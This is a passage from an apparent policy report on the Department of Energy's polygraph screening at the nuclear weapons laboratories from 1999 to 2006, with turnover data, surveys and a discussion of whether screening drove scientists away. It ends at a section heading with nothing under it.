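Redmond's panel most harshly criticised the department's headquarters, which had issued inconsistent instructions, ignored senior laboratory managers and met resistance in a "dictatorial" manner. The panel wanted those managers to help choose who took the test, partly because they knew which secrets needed protecting and partly so that they could persuade their staff. It warned that the programme would not work "until it is accepted by those who are subject to it". The panel thus supported screening but believed that it could succeed only with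 the consent that the laboratories were withholding. It did not estimate how many scientists would leave if the laboratories continued to withhold that consent.

### Secretary Abraham's proposal of 2003

In April 2003, after the National Research Council had advised against relying on polygraph screening, Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham proposed keeping the existing rules, including all eight categories of post they covered. The Department of Energy's *Office of Counterintelligence; Polygraph Examination Regulations* (2003) gives the reasoning.

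Congress had told the department to design a programme that would minimise the risk of disclosing classified information. Officials thought Congress had ranked leaks as the most important harm to avoid, but not that it wanted them prevented whatever the resources required, because a programme that used too many resources would itself weaken national security. The department argued that when the Council weighed the benefits of screening against other harms, including the loss of skilled people, the result depended largely on the Council's own value judgements. Even a lenient test would identify some people who should not have access to secrets. The department also did not want to appear to relax its controls while the country was at war over weapons of mass destruction.

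The Council's fallback advice was that an agency that insisted on screening should use the results only to prompt further investigation. The Department of Energy replied that it already did so.

Abraham's officials were right that the evidence alone could not settle the question, since how accurate a test must be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. But the loss of weapons scientists can damage national security, just as wasted money can, and the department did not estimate that loss. It also assumed that a test that catches a few spies must be better than no test, but it may not be if officials trust the test and relax their other precautions. The Joint Security Commission had found an example in a 1993 CIA study, which listed as a benefit of the polygraph that the agency could manage with minimal internal security checks on its information systems.

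Senator Bingaman similarly objected to Abraham's plan, warning that false confidence in the polygraph "can be the real danger to national security", according to the Congressional Research Service. Senator Domenici, who in 1999 had asked only that the department test people carefully, now called the system "too much an affront" and hoped officials would reconsider. They did within five months, when McSlarrow announced plans to cut the posts subject to testing from about 20,000 to about 4,500, as reported in Government Executive's *Fewer employees at Energy Department to undergo lie-detector tests* (2003).

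## The case for testing only a few posts

In September 2003 the department retreated to a position close to one an official inquiry had recommended the year before. On this view, some secrets justify an intrusive test, but few people have regular access to them. The laboratories lose scientists mainly when officials test too many people or handle the testing badly.

### The Hamre commission

In October 2000 Richardson asked John Hamre, a former deputy secretary of defence, to lead an inquiry into how the laboratories could protect secrets without harming their science. Its 19 members included a former director of the CIA and the first energy secretary, and they reported in May 2002.

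The Commission on Science and Security found that the department's policies put its security and its science at risk. Scientists and security staff were no longer working together properly. The commission met no scientist who thought protecting secrets was unimportant, and no security officer who thought scientists could do without outside colleagues, but the two groups disagreed about what needed protecting and how much. The department had no system for ranking its secrets by risk, so it could not weigh the benefit of a security measure against the harm to research.

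In *Science and Security at Risk*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Hamre described the department's secret work as a few "islands" in an "ocean" of unclassified science. After the Wen Ho Lee case and the missing hard drives, officials had applied new security measures across the department, even at laboratories that did only unclassified work. Hamre thought this had lowered morale, above all at the three weapons laboratories, where staff felt that officials had imposed the measures arbitrarily. He warned that the country could lose top scientists if it left them out of decisions about security, but he gave no figures for departures.

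The commission wanted a polygraph policy like the Defense Department's, which used the test chiefly for investigations and only "sparingly" for screening, when a programme needed exceptional security. It also wanted laboratory staff to help write security policy through a council chaired by the deputy energy secretary. According to the American Institute of Physics, the Energy Department announced that it had begun to carry out 39 of the 45 recommendations. In *A Report of The Commission on Science and Security*, Witkowsky, the commission's director, thought it too early to measure any results. Ten months after the department released the commission's report, Abraham proposed keeping the polygraph rules unchanged.

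### McSlarrow changes his mind

McSlarrow told senators on 4 September 2003 that the National Research Council's study had "moved" him, and he recommended compulsory tests only for people with regular access to the most sensitive information (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, *DOE Polygraph Program*, 2003). That would cut the number tested from potentially more than 20,000 to about 4,500. The tests would cover intelligence and counterintelligence staff, people in Special Access Programs, and the people, probably fewer than 1,000, who regularly used the department's own Top Secret information. About 6,000 others could be tested at random.

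These figures probably overstate the relief for scientists. McSlarrow wanted to stop automatically testing everyone in the Personnel Security and Assurance Programs, which covered people responsible for nuclear materials. Many of them, perhaps most, had no routine access to the most sensitive secrets. They presumably included many of the guards and drivers whose tests had delayed scientists' tests. McSlarrow did not say how many of the people coming off the list were scientists.

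He gave staffing as one of his reasons. He had considered that people important to national security might choose other work because they objected to the test, as Steven Aftergood had argued in 1999. He also thought that false positives could interrupt valuable careers and, if there were enough of them, lower morale across much of the workforce. He saw these as risks and did not claim that they had already weakened the workforce. He knew of "a couple of instances" in which people had moved to other work within the complex to avoid the test, and he saw no sign that the workforce was unable to do its job.

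Senator Bingaman welcomed the cut but told McSlarrow that "it certainly is not where the logic would lead us." He estimated that the department would still test about 5,000 people every five years and, at the error rate in the National Research Council's example, put about 800 innocent people under suspicion. McSlarrow disputed that error rate and replied that false positives would do employees little harm if officials never acted on a test result alone. Bingaman said this did not deal with morale, and McSlarrow agreed. Bingaman guessed that the polygraph deterred as many people from working at the laboratories as it deterred spies, but admitted he had no scientific basis for this.

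Senator Domenici had heard from many employees who doubted whether they wanted to stay in national security work if they had to take a polygraph test. He expected the new plan to relieve them greatly. Tauscher disagreed, because a single false positive could ruin a career whether the department tested 20,000 people or 6,000. But she accepted that the polygraph might be useful for scientists and security staff in the most highly classified areas. Stephen Fienberg, the statistician who had chaired the National Research Council's review, also thought there might be a place for testing a small number of people if officials fully acknowledged the test's limits.

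Fienberg told the senators that the department's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, began polygraph screening at its Oak Ridge site in Tennessee in the 1940s and at one point regularly tested well over 5,000 people. Nine people confessed early on to stealing material, but a closer look showed that nothing had been stolen. After protests, the commission asked five scientists sympathetic to the polygraph to review the programme, and even they found major problems. The commission ended the programme in 1953. Bingaman quoted the commission's finding that false positives had harmed morale and recruitment, though neither he nor Fienberg gave any staffing figures. McSlarrow had not looked at the episode.

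### What a shorter list changes

Testing fewer people produces fewer false positives but does not make the test more accurate. If 2% of loyal employees fail, a round of tests produces about 400 false positives among 20,000 people and about 90 among 4,500. Each loyal employee tested still has a 2% chance of failing, and the share of accusations that are false stays the same unless spies are more common in the posts still tested.

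The argument for a short list is that the danger is concentrated in a few posts, while objections to testing are more widespread. If departures rise in proportion to the number of people liable to testing, cutting the list to 4,500 leaves 22.5% of the departures. The shorter list then gives more security for each scientist lost as long as those 4,500 posts account for more than 22.5% of the harm that testing could prevent. Hamre's description of islands in an ocean implies a much higher share. He may well have been right, but according to his own commission, the department had no way to calculate it.

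The assumption about departures could also be wrong. The people with the most sensitive knowledge may be the hardest to replace. If so, each departure from the short list would do more harm than the average departure from the long one.

### The rules of 2005 and 2006

In January 2005 the Department of Energy turned McSlarrow's plan into a proposed rule. Officials acknowledged that managers at the weapons laboratories had raised concerns about morale and recruitment, and wrote that false positives risked depriving the country of people "who may not be easily replaced". The department had treated the loss of skilled people in April 2003 largely as a value judgement by the National Research Council, but now cited it as one of its reasons for testing fewer people. It still did not estimate how large that loss might be.

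The proposal drew far less response than the 1999 proposal. Only ten sources sent written comments, nearly all strongly opposed to compulsory screening, and nobody spoke at the hearing. Staff may have been less angry by 2005, but the department also held its only hearing in Washington this time, far from the weapons laboratories.

The Department of Energy went further in the final rule, which took effect on 30 October 2006. It ended general polygraph screening and replaced it with a counterintelligence evaluation, mainly a review of the person's security file, for applicants to high-risk posts and every five years for people already in them. A polygraph would follow in only five situations:

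- the evaluation reveals signs of secret or hostile dealings with foreigners;
- an employee is to work on another agency's activities, and that agency requires a test;
- an employee is to move temporarily to another agency, and that agency asks for a test;
- an employee comes up in a random selection;
- officials are investigating a specific incident.

Only the first applies to applicants, so a recruit like those Douglas Post was trying to hire could expect to join without a polygraph but might have to take one later.

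Some commenters had again warned about morale, retention and recruitment. The department answered that it could not abandon the test altogether because Congress had ordered a polygraph programme. To justify ending general screening, it cited the National Research Council's review and the practices of the intelligence agencies. The second reason is puzzling, since the department's own 2005 proposal had noted that several of those agencies used the polygraph in hiring and in periodic checks on staff.

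The department expected to test 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2006–2007, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Service compares this with the earlier figure of more than 20,000, but that figure includes everyone liable to testing, not just those the department expected to test. The old programme had tested just under 1,500 people by November 2000, so the new one could well have tested as many people each year. Many more also remained liable to random selection. The rule gives no total, but McSlarrow's estimates of 4,500 and 6,000 suggest a pool of around 10,000.

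The change should therefore have most helped people who resented being on the list and least helped those who had to take the test.

### Features meant to keep scientists

Reformers proposed several other ways to limit losses, and the department adopted some of them.

| Feature | What the 2006 rule provides | Evidence that it limits losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Graded access | Tests only in the five situations | Fewer tests mean fewer false positives; no data on departures |
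| No adverse decision on a test alone | Applies to both jobs and access to secrets | Most people who fail are innocent; no data on departures |
| Appeal | Reconsideration by a senior official | None |
| Recording | Audio and video of every test | None |
| Consulting staff beforehand | No requirement | Complaints where officials did not consult; no test of the remedy |

Requiring other evidence before acting on a test has the best scientific support, because it follows the National Research Council's advice, but a false positive can still harm the person tested. Fienberg told the senators that no second scientific test could separate spies from the innocent, and that another polygraph was "simply not good enough". Mark Mallah, the former FBI agent, needed almost two years to clear his name.

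The appeal is also a limited safeguard. When an evaluation is inconclusive, the counterintelligence director may convene a review board, which the director or a deputy chairs. Three commenters asked for independent oversight of the tests, and the department refused, citing its complaint forms, training standards and outside quality reviews. It also would not routinely give people the recordings of their own tests, though they could request them under freedom of information or privacy law.

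People who refused a test gained little. The department must reject applicants who refuse a required test. It must cut off access for employees who refuse, and may then review their clearances. Under the 1999 rules, nobody had lost a Q clearance for refusing. Someone like John Hobson, the Livermore computer scientist who intended to refuse, was now less likely to be called for a test but had more to lose if he was.

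Two less prominent provisions could matter for hiring. Job advertisements should mention that a post may involve a polygraph, so new staff at least know the terms before they join. The secretary can also agree to waive a test in the interest of national security. Congress had forbidden the department to consider the laboratories' scientific vitality when granting waivers, but the 2006 rule has no such ban.

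McSlarrow handled consultation better than the officials Redmond's panel had criticised. He held two long video conferences with the laboratory directors and asked them to tell him where he was wrong. But he kept the review "close-hold", so most scientists learned of the plan only when he announced it.

### Threats outside the chosen posts

Testing only a few posts can miss a spy who holds a different one. The Congressional Research Service raised the possibility that the new programme was too constrained to protect classified information as the law required. McSlarrow had himself stressed that the weapons laboratories kept nuclear material in the same place as secrets about nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. Someone who handled the material, or regularly read weapons data classified only as Secret, might do great harm without holding one of the tested posts.

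The department had partly provided for this. Managers could add posts after a risk assessment, including posts with access to large quantities of nuclear material. The random pool included administrators of classified computer systems and people who regularly used certain weapons data below Top Secret. But random tests would catch few spies. If officials tested 5% of the pool each year and the test caught 40% of the spies who took it, a spy in the pool would have a 2% chance of being caught each year. The rest of the benefit would have to come from deterrence. The National Research Council thought random tests probably deterred people more than predictable ones, but Fienberg said his committee had found no scientific evidence that the polygraph deterred anyone.

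A better argument for the short list is that the long one also offered little protection. At its old pace of roughly 1,000 tests a year, the department could have tested each of the 20,000 people on the long list about once every 20 years. It could have tested the 4,500 on the short list about every four and a half years, just inside the five-year limit. McSlarrow also argued for "defense in depth", in which background checks, financial reviews and other precautions compensate for one another's failures. Those precautions would still apply to a spy outside the tested posts.

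### The rule since 2006

The rule has changed little, if at all, since 2006. In the Code of Federal Regulations as of 12 August 2026, the sections on who must undergo an evaluation, when the department may require a polygraph and how to seek a waiver match the 2006 text. The source note for the whole part, in a July 2026 copy of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Counterintelligence Evaluation Program*, still cites the September 2006 rule. The number of tests could have changed considerably since then, because it depends on how many people are added by managers or selected at random by officials, and on what other agencies demand.

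Hamre's commission had held up the Defense Department as a model of restraint, but the department increased its counterintelligence screening in 2008. By September 2026 it was using polygraphs to hunt for a leaker, an effort Schneid (2026) calls "sweeping" in *What the Pentagon’s Sweeping Polygraph Hunt Has Revealed*.

No one appears to have published a comparison of morale or hiring at the weapons laboratories before and after the 2006 rule. McSlarrow had recommended reviewing the programme within two years of the rule taking effect. The Congressional Research Service wrote about the programme a few months after that period ended, but mentioned no review and gave no staffing figures. The rule change offered an unusually good chance to test the protesters' prediction. If polygraphs had been driving scientists out, resignations should have fallen further among those who no longer had to take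 them than among colleagues who still did.

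## Did scientists leave or avoid the weapons laboratories?

The weapons laboratories lost scientists in 1999–2001, and many of the staff who stayed were furious about security, but only a handful of known departures have been traced to the polygraph. The available turnover figures make a mass exodus unlikely. However, they have gaps at Los Alamos and Livermore in the years of the protests, so a smaller loss could easily be missing from them.

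### Scientists who left

Hoffman (2000) reported in *Polygraph Bill Raises Concerns*, an Albuquerque Journal article, that several scientists abandoned weapons work at Los Alamos in 1999. Hoffman gives no names, number or stated reasons, though the preceding sentence describes how much lab scientists despised the polygraph. Scientists who gave up weapons work may also have stayed at the laboratory. The few cases McSlarrow knew of in 2003 were moves within the complex. Such moves take a scientist away from the weapons programme but never appear in a laboratory's turnover.

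The scientists interviewed by Hafner (2000, *COMMERCIAL NEWS*) had left. Pete Beckman, a 36-year-old computer scientist, quit Los Alamos in April 2000 and took four colleagues with him to TurboLinux, a software company. His group had been writing software to simulate nuclear tests, much like Douglas Post's group at Livermore. Beckman said he hadn't minded earning 30% less than he could in private industry, "but you can only put up with so much." Hafner connects his departure with the Wen Ho Lee case.

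Six other scientists left Sandia's California site to found Eksigent, a company based on a sensor they had invented there. One of them, Dave Rakestraw, agreed that the Lee prosecution had affected Sandia, but talked more about growing competition for research money and the lure of "winning the lottery" with a start-up. Robert Dye, a materials scientist, left Los Alamos after 11 years for a nanotechnology firm. Neither they nor Beckman mentioned the polygraph to Hafner.

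The clearest case of a resignation over the polygraph came later. Alan Zelicoff, a physician, was one of the nine senior scientists who wrote Sandia's 1999 study. In May 2003 he published an article in the Washington Post calling polygraphs "worse than worthless". By his account in *The Polygraph vs. National Security*, his supervisor suspended him without pay within days and barred him from a disease-reporting system he had invented. After he told his outside partners about the ban and kept criticising the polygraph in public, she suspended him again. He resigned when Sandia's president did not answer his appeal.

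Zelicoff resigned two years too late to count towards the losses of 1999–2001, and he left because of how Sandia treated a critic, not because he had failed or refused a test. His account is better evidence about the people who stayed. Sandia employees had told him of four-hour interrogations, questions about their medical histories and repeated tests after a first failure. He says none of them dared complain to managers, for fear of losing their jobs. If he is right, the number of resignations would greatly understate how much the staff resented the tests.

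### What insiders told politicians and reporters

In June 2000 Richardson asked Howard Baker, a former senator, and Lee Hamilton, a former congressman, to review the disappearance of two hard drives at Los Alamos. *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* (Baker and Hamilton, 2000) concluded that the Lee affair, a recent fire and the hard-drive inquiry had together "devastated morale and productivity". Employees described FBI agents and crime-scene tape in their workspace, and colleagues who had taken out second mortgages to pay lawyers. Baker and Hamilton believed that the laboratories had already become less able to attract and keep top talent.

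They did not list the polygraph among the causes, but noted separately that Los Alamos scientists strongly opposed it on philosophical and scientific grounds. They said it was well beyond their remit to judge whether its benefits outweighed "the possible national security losses in accelerating attrition", and welcomed the National Academy of Sciences' coming study of the costs and benefits. That study did not count departures either.

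Baker and Hamilton also printed anonymous comments from two round-table sessions with weapons designers and members of the nuclear emergency team that used the drives. One employee blamed "this emphasis on punishment" for the loss of half of the laboratory's computing-science people in three years. The loss may have been real in some groups. Hafner reported that 14 of the 34 full-time staff (41%) of Los Alamos's Advanced Computing Laboratory had left in the past year or were preparing to leave. But the session was in August 2000, so the employee's three years began about 19 months before the department's first polygraph notice. The word "punishment" also fits the investigations and the threat of prosecution better than it fits a screening test that few people had yet taken.

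John Browne, the director of Los Alamos, sounded calmer in 2000 than when he had warned his staff about the polygraph the year before. In Route Fifty's interview *Lab focuses on retaining staff* (2000), he said overall attrition had not changed appreciably compared with the past five years. He said Los Alamos had lost people in key fields such as computer science, but that private-sector jobs and cuts to research and travel budgets had "just as much to do with people leaving" as security did. Browne was trying to recruit and had reason to sound reassuring, but his staff could check the attrition figure, and he did not claim that security had no effect.

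Senator Domenici was much more pessimistic that September. In the Senate debate *ENERGY AND WATER DEVELOPMENT APPROPRIATIONS ACT, 2001* (Domenici, 2000), he said that the "superscientists" were beginning to quit. He said that the share of new scientists accepting offers was very low compared with five years earlier and that the number planning to leave was very high, and he promised to put the acceptance figures in the record. He also said that some veterans resented being asked to take lie detector tests and had "decided they are just not going to do that." But Domenici was asking for more money for laboratories in his own state, and he named other causes, including travel limits, the FBI's treatment of the staff and an improved retirement offer from the University of California, which ran Los Alamos and Livermore.

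Others disagreed about whether the polygraph affected recruitment and retention. Steven Aftergood told a reporter in November 2000 that he knew it had affected recruitment across the department and that it had "probably" affected retention, but he gave no figures, according to a news story archived by FAS (2000). At Livermore, scientists were resigning from the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser then under construction. An official named Houghton acknowledged that some Livermore employees had to take polygraphs but insisted that the budget had caused the recent resignations (*Scientists Leaving Ignition Facility* (2000)).

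### What Sandia's staff said they would do

Nine senior scientists at Sandia quoted a survey of the laboratory's employees in their October 1999 study. One of them, Rob Easterling, had reported the results a month earlier in a commentary on the department's proposed rule.

An estimated 27% of the technical staff said they would not have applied to Sandia if it had required a polygraph. If their own position required one, 9% would transfer out of it and another 23% might, while 2% would resign and another 13% might. About half expected the tests to have a somewhat negative effect on morale, another third expected a very negative effect, and 3% expected a positive one.

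These are stated preferences, which show what people said they would do rather than what they did. Staff answered at the height of the protests, when threatening to leave committed them to nothing and might have influenced the rule. The senior scientists' study does not report how many people responded or what share did not, and angry people may have been more likely to respond. The 27% figure is especially hard to interpret because everyone who gave that answer had taken a job at Sandia, some perhaps decades earlier.

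The order of the answers is more believable than their size, because a graduate who doesn't apply loses very little, an employee who transfers may lose a speciality, and one who resigns gives up a salary and possibly a pension. In a group of 1,000 technical staff, the firm answers imply 90 transfers and 20 resignations. If the real pattern was similar, most of the damage would have been to recruitment and to the weapons programme's share of existing staff, and turnover figures would have shown almost none of it.

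### Hiring at Sandia

*Labs Report Hires, Morale Plummeting* (Fleck, 2000) reports from a congressional forum in Albuquerque that Sandia had hired fewer than 100 people that year by late August, compared with more than 400 the year before. Joan Woodard, Sandia's second-in-command, blamed the budget. A laboratory that cannot pay new staff makes few offers, so the drop is not evidence that recruits were turning Sandia down. Woodard did say that compulsory polygraphs made recruiting harder, along with spy scandals, travel restrictions and micromanagement by the department.

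Sandia's hiring recovered along with its budget. In early 2001, with the budget up by nearly $200 million, Woodard planned to hire about 500 people a year for roughly the next five years, half of them technical professionals. *State of the Labs 2001*, an interview in Sandia's own newspaper (Frazier, Murphy and Burroughs, 2001), reported that about 85% of people who received offers were accepting them, compared with about 75% in the division that did mainly science and technology.

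Congress had widened the polygraph requirement only months before, so most recruits were evidently willing to join while the law was at its broadest. But many of those jobs would not have required a test, and the acceptance rate leaves out people who did not apply because of the polygraph. Woodard gave no rate from before 1999 for comparison. The gap between the science division and the rest of the laboratory could reflect objections to the polygraph, or just better offers elsewhere for young scientists.

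By March 2003, Sandia had hired 1,300 employees in two years, according to *Annual Lab News State of the Labs interview* (Frazier, Murphy and Burroughs). The department had not yet narrowed its polygraph rules.

### Turnover across the weapons complex

The best turnover figures come from *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2005), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress. It covers critically skilled workers at the three laboratories, four production plants and the Nevada Test Site. These workers, who numbered about 10,200 in 2003, have skills that the sites need to maintain the nuclear stockpile and cannot readily hire on the open market.

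GAO put turnover among critically skilled workers at the eight sites at 3.92% for fiscal years 2000–2003, including retirements. This must be an annual average, because five of the sites recorded 1,094 departures over the four years, more than a tenth of the critically skilled workforce at all eight. At Sandia, 438 critically skilled workers left and 866 joined. Nearly all the 20 programme managers GAO interviewed thought their sites had the skilled people they needed.

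These figures are reassuring about the complex as a whole, but they are seriously incomplete, with data missing from the protest years at two of the three weapons laboratories. Los Alamos could not supply the necessary data for fiscal 2000 or 2001, and Livermore could not supply them for fiscal 2000, which began in October 1999, the month Congress made screening compulsory. GAO's period excludes fiscal 1999, when the department announced the tests. GAO also could not count critically skilled hires at Los Alamos or Livermore, which mostly did not recruit directly into those posts.

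Other sources give turnover for smaller groups:

| Group | Period | Turnover | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading research laboratories | Traditional level | About 4% a year | Hafner |
| Advanced Computing Laboratory, Los Alamos | Year to September 2000, including people preparing to leave | 41% | Hafner |
| Some computing groups at Sandia | 2000 | 11% | Hafner |
| Some parts of Livermore | 2000 | 12% | Hafner |
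| Sandia's California site | One calendar year, apparently 2000 | Nearly 10% | Frazier and colleagues |
| Critically skilled workers, with the gaps described above | Fiscal 2000–2003 | 3.92% a year | GAO |

Hafner wrote that overall attrition at the laboratories had recently reached double digits. That is hard to reconcile with Browne's statement or GAO's average, and the specific rates in the article all come from small or fast-growing fields. Losses were probably heavy in computing and ordinary elsewhere. Los Alamos told the department in July 2000 that its computer scientists were leaving at twice the rate of other workers. It asked to pay them more and offer hiring bonuses, and the department agreed within weeks.

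The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Recruitment and Retention at the Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratories* (2002) came close to filling the gap in GAO's figures but published no turnover rates. It examined workforce documents for fiscal 1999–2002 and found that both laboratories had developed indicators to track critically skilled employees and had introduced signing bonuses and monthly stipends for jobs with high turnover. It concluded that it was too early to measure whether these efforts were working.

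### Other reasons to leave

At least seven other things could have driven scientists away in the same two years.

| Cause | What happened | Who should have been most affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technology boom | Companies offered stock options and, to senior scientists, about 50% more pay | Computer scientists and staff near Silicon Valley |
| Budget shortage | Sandia cut its hiring by more than three-quarters | People who wanted to join Sandia |
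| Cuts to research and travel | Congress cut the share of their budgets that laboratories could spend on research of their own choosing from 6% to 4%, and capped travel | Scientists who published and attended conferences |
| Lee prosecution | Prosecutors charged Lee in December 1999 and settled for one count in 2000 | Los Alamos staff and Asian American scientists |
| FBI inquiry | Agents questioned staff about the missing hard drives from June 2000 | Weapons designers and the emergency team at Los Alamos |
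| Los Alamos fire | A wildfire struck the town and laboratory in May 2000 | Los Alamos staff |
| Retirement offer | The University of California improved its terms | Older staff at Los Alamos and Livermore |

The technology boom is the explanation that best fits the known departures. Losses were heaviest in computing and at the sites closest to Silicon Valley, and many of those who left went to start-ups. In April 2000 Sandia's president, C. Paul Robinson, called the departures "still not alarming" but higher than before, and attributed them to Silicon Valley's expansion towards Livermore (Frazier and Murphy, 2000, *A tough year for Sandia*). More than 100 Sandia employees were on leave to start companies, under a scheme the laboratory promoted. At the California site, the biggest increase was in retirements, often by people starting second careers.

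Hafner reported that NASA's Ames Research Center, in Silicon Valley, had also lost several high-level engineers to start-ups, even though the Energy Department's polygraph rules did not apply there. This suggests that the polygraph was not the main cause of the weapons laboratories' losses.

The recovery supports the same conclusion. By early 2004 all three weapons laboratories had been recruiting and keeping good scientists for the past few years, and had rehired some who had left during the boom, according to *NUKE LAB "BRAIN DRAIN" STOPPED* (2004), which summarises an Aviation Week article. The job market and the laboratories' budgets had changed by then, but the department did not replace its broad polygraph rules until 2006. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2024) found that in fiscal 2018–2022 the contractors running the weapons sites generally met their staffing plans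 and had attrition comparable to the government's.

This evidence does not rule out an effect from the polygraph, because the causes may have worked together. A good offer from a start-up made it easier to act on a grievance about security, much as Tom Reitter had predicted at the Livermore hearing. Beckman had tolerated the lower pay for nearly four years, until the job became less enjoyable. A departure like that cannot sensibly be attributed to money or security alone.

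The Lee case is also hard to separate from the polygraph. Lee took a polygraph in 1998, and the examiner found strong signs that he was telling the truth. Two other examiners agreed. *New lie detector order at nuclear labs will hurt security, critic charges* (Spohn, 2000) describes an article by Aftergood in *Science*, which reports that the FBI then reviewed the same data and decided that he had failed. A colleague who left because of what happened to Lee might well have had that test in mind.

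### What a one-point rise in turnover would look like

If the polygraph raised annual turnover among the 10,200 critically skilled workers by one percentage point, about 102 more people would leave each year, a quarter more than the 400 or so who would have left anyway. Chance typically moves a yearly total of 400 by about 20 in either direction (roughly the square root of 400), so the increase would be clear in complete yearly figures.

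GAO's published average could not reveal a one-point rise in departures. If the rise lasted one year, it would add only a quarter of a point to a four-year average, and GAO's period includes no years before the protests for comparison. If all the extra departures happened at Los Alamos and Livermore in the years missing from the data, they would not affect the average.

Sandia's four-year total of 438 departures is complete, but it also can't be used to isolate the polygraph's effect. At the average turnover rate, it implies a workforce of about 2,800 critically skilled people, so a rise of one percentage point in turnover would mean about 28 extra departures in a year. Chance alone could move the four-year total by about 21.

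Whether a one-point rise in the yearly departure rate is realistic depends on who reacted. In Sandia's case, 2% of staff said they would resign. If the same share of the roughly 1,500 people the department had tested by November 2000 resigned, the laboratories and plants lost about 30 people, which would be hard to distinguish from chance even with perfect yearly figures. But if 2% of all 10,200 critically skilled workers resigned because they expected a test, the loss would be 204 people, equal to a one-point rise lasting two years.

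Even a clear jump in turnover would not be enough to show that the polygraph caused it. Suppose one in seven workers was in computing, and turnover in that group rose from 4% to 11%, the rate Hafner reported for some of Sandia's computing groups. Overall turnover would then rise by one percentage point even if the polygraph had driven nobody away.

### Records that could settle the question

As with the 2006 rule, the best test would compare people subject to polygraph testing with colleagues who were not. Researchers could do this for 1999–2001 if the laboratories' personnel records show who held a post subject to testing and when they started in it. Two physicists in the same division could have had the same outside offers, travel cap and FBI presence at work, while only one of them faced a polygraph. If the polygraph requirement drove people out, the extra resignations among those subject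 to it should have started when they learned they could be tested.

If 6% of the liable group and 5% of the other group left each year, this comparison would need about 5,000 person-years of records for each group (a person-year is one person employed for one year) just to distinguish the difference from chance. Several years of records from all three laboratories might be enough.

Records would have to separate resignations from retirements and include transfers out of programmes that required a polygraph test. Refusals may be harder to find, because the department could not note them in a federal employee's personnel file, but lists of people who lost access to a programme might show them. Exit interviews would help explain why people left, although those who want a good reference don't always give their real reasons.

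Some staffing and hiring data existed at the time. The inspector general's auditors read Los Alamos and Livermore's semi-annual reports on their critically skilled staff, and Domenici told the Senate that the number of offers and acceptances was known. The most direct test of the claim about recruitment would be yearly counts of declined offers, with the reasons candidates gave and whether each job required a polygraph.

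Even those counts would leave out people who never applied. The best way to estimate their number would be to compare applications for similar jobs advertised with and without a polygraph. The 2006 rule may have made that possible, since advertisements are now supposed to mention that a job may involve a polygraph.

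## What technical workers say about vetting in surveys

Personnel records don't include people who never applied, but researchers can survey them to find out why. Sandia polled its staff about the polygraph in 1999, but most researchers since then have asked about security clearances in general, and people dislike the clearance process for at least four reasons. They may resent intrusive questions, with or without a polygraph. They may be unable to wait months for an answer. A rule on drug use or foreign ties may disqualify them, or they may wrongly believe that it does. Finally, they may not want to work for the military or the government, in which case no change to the vetting would win them over. The protesters at the weapons laboratories mostly had the first complaint, so a survey that doesn't separate these reasons is weak evidence about polygraphs.

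### People already drawn to government work

*The Future of Civilians in National Security* (Kuzminski, Grogan and Pouchet, 2023) reports on a survey about civilian careers in national security, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, ran in February and March 2022. CNAS advertised the survey through colleges in every state, professional associations and social media. It received 261 responses and held online focus groups with 59 people. Nearly all the participants had attended or were attending college, and some were engineers, but this was not a sample of scientists.

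The researchers asked respondents to choose between two hypothetical offers, a federal job "on a portfolio that matters to you" and a private job on a related subject at twice the salary. The 122 people who answered split evenly. Kuzminski told Federal News Network that the result surprised her, because anyone who took the time to answer presumably had some interest in government. She said the main reason people preferred the private job was the long wait for a government one, rather than the pay. People expect to start a new job within about a month, she said, and some could not wait the year and a half or two years that a government job might take.

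The even split doesn't confirm her explanation, because the two offers differed in both salary and employer, and respondents could imagine any wait and any vetting. The explanation came from the focus groups, where some participants also said that private companies made decisions faster and held people more accountable for results. To isolate the effect of delay, the researchers would have had to offer some respondents the same government job with an immediate start.

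In another question, respondents chose which of three statements best matched their view of the clearance process, ranging from finding it straightforward to finding it "confusing or intimidating" and not feeling equipped to navigate it. This measures confidence in handling the process more than objection to it, since someone can understand a polygraph and still refuse to take one. The published questionnaire does not mention the polygraph.

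Participants in the focus groups and interviews described problems closer to the complaint about intrusion. One man's grandparents both died abroad while investigators were reviewing him, and he felt he could not go to the funeral without raising suspicions. Another person, who had relatives and acquaintances abroad, objected to officials "adjudicating your personal relationships" and had almost gone into the private sector because of the clearance process. A faster investigation would have shortened both experiences but would not have addressed the second person's objection.

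### A survey that asked about the polygraph

ClearanceJobs' *(Uncleared) and Confused* reports a survey that did ask about polygraphs. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with security clearances, ran the survey in February 2023 with the Intelligence and National Security Foundation, a non-profit. They used a commercial survey panel to reach 905 US citizens aged 18 to 30 who lived or studied in California, Colorado, Florida, Maryland, Texas, Virginia or Washington, D.C.

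The first question was whether respondents would consider applying for a job that required a clearance. Of those who answered, 55% said yes, 24% said maybe, 8% were not sure and 13% said no. A later question, "Would any of these requirements prevent you from applying for a job?", listed six requirements separately, and 46% of respondents said none of them would.

Having to report drug or alcohol use put off the most people, at 21%, followed by having to report mental health struggles, at 20%. Each of the other four requirements would have stopped between 9% and 19% of respondents: taking a polygraph, undergoing a background investigation, waiting for a clearance before starting work, and reporting foreign relatives. The share deterred by the polygraph was therefore lower than at Sandia, where 27% of technical staff had said they would not have applied if the laboratory had required one.

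Dropping the polygraph would probably win back fewer people than objected to it. Only 54% of respondents objected to any of the six requirements, but the shares for each requirement add up to 92%, so those who objected chose 1.7 requirements on average. Someone who dislikes both the polygraph and the background investigation would still stay away if only the polygraph were dropped.

Some of the respondents who objected to the polygraph would not have applied for a cleared job without it. If most of the objections came from the 13% who ruled out a cleared job at the start, recruiters would lose very few candidates to the test. ClearanceJobs did not publish how many respondents gave both answers.

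It's also uncertain how well the result applies to scientists. Of the respondents who had a degree or were studying for one, 37% were in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. ClearanceJobs says demographic differences mostly didn't affect the results, but it gives no separate figures for this group. The question also didn't specify the type of polygraph. A respondent worried about past drug use would have good reason to fear a full-scope test, which covers drugs, but much less reason to fear the counterintelligence-scope test that the Energy Department used.

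### Rules that applicants misunderstand

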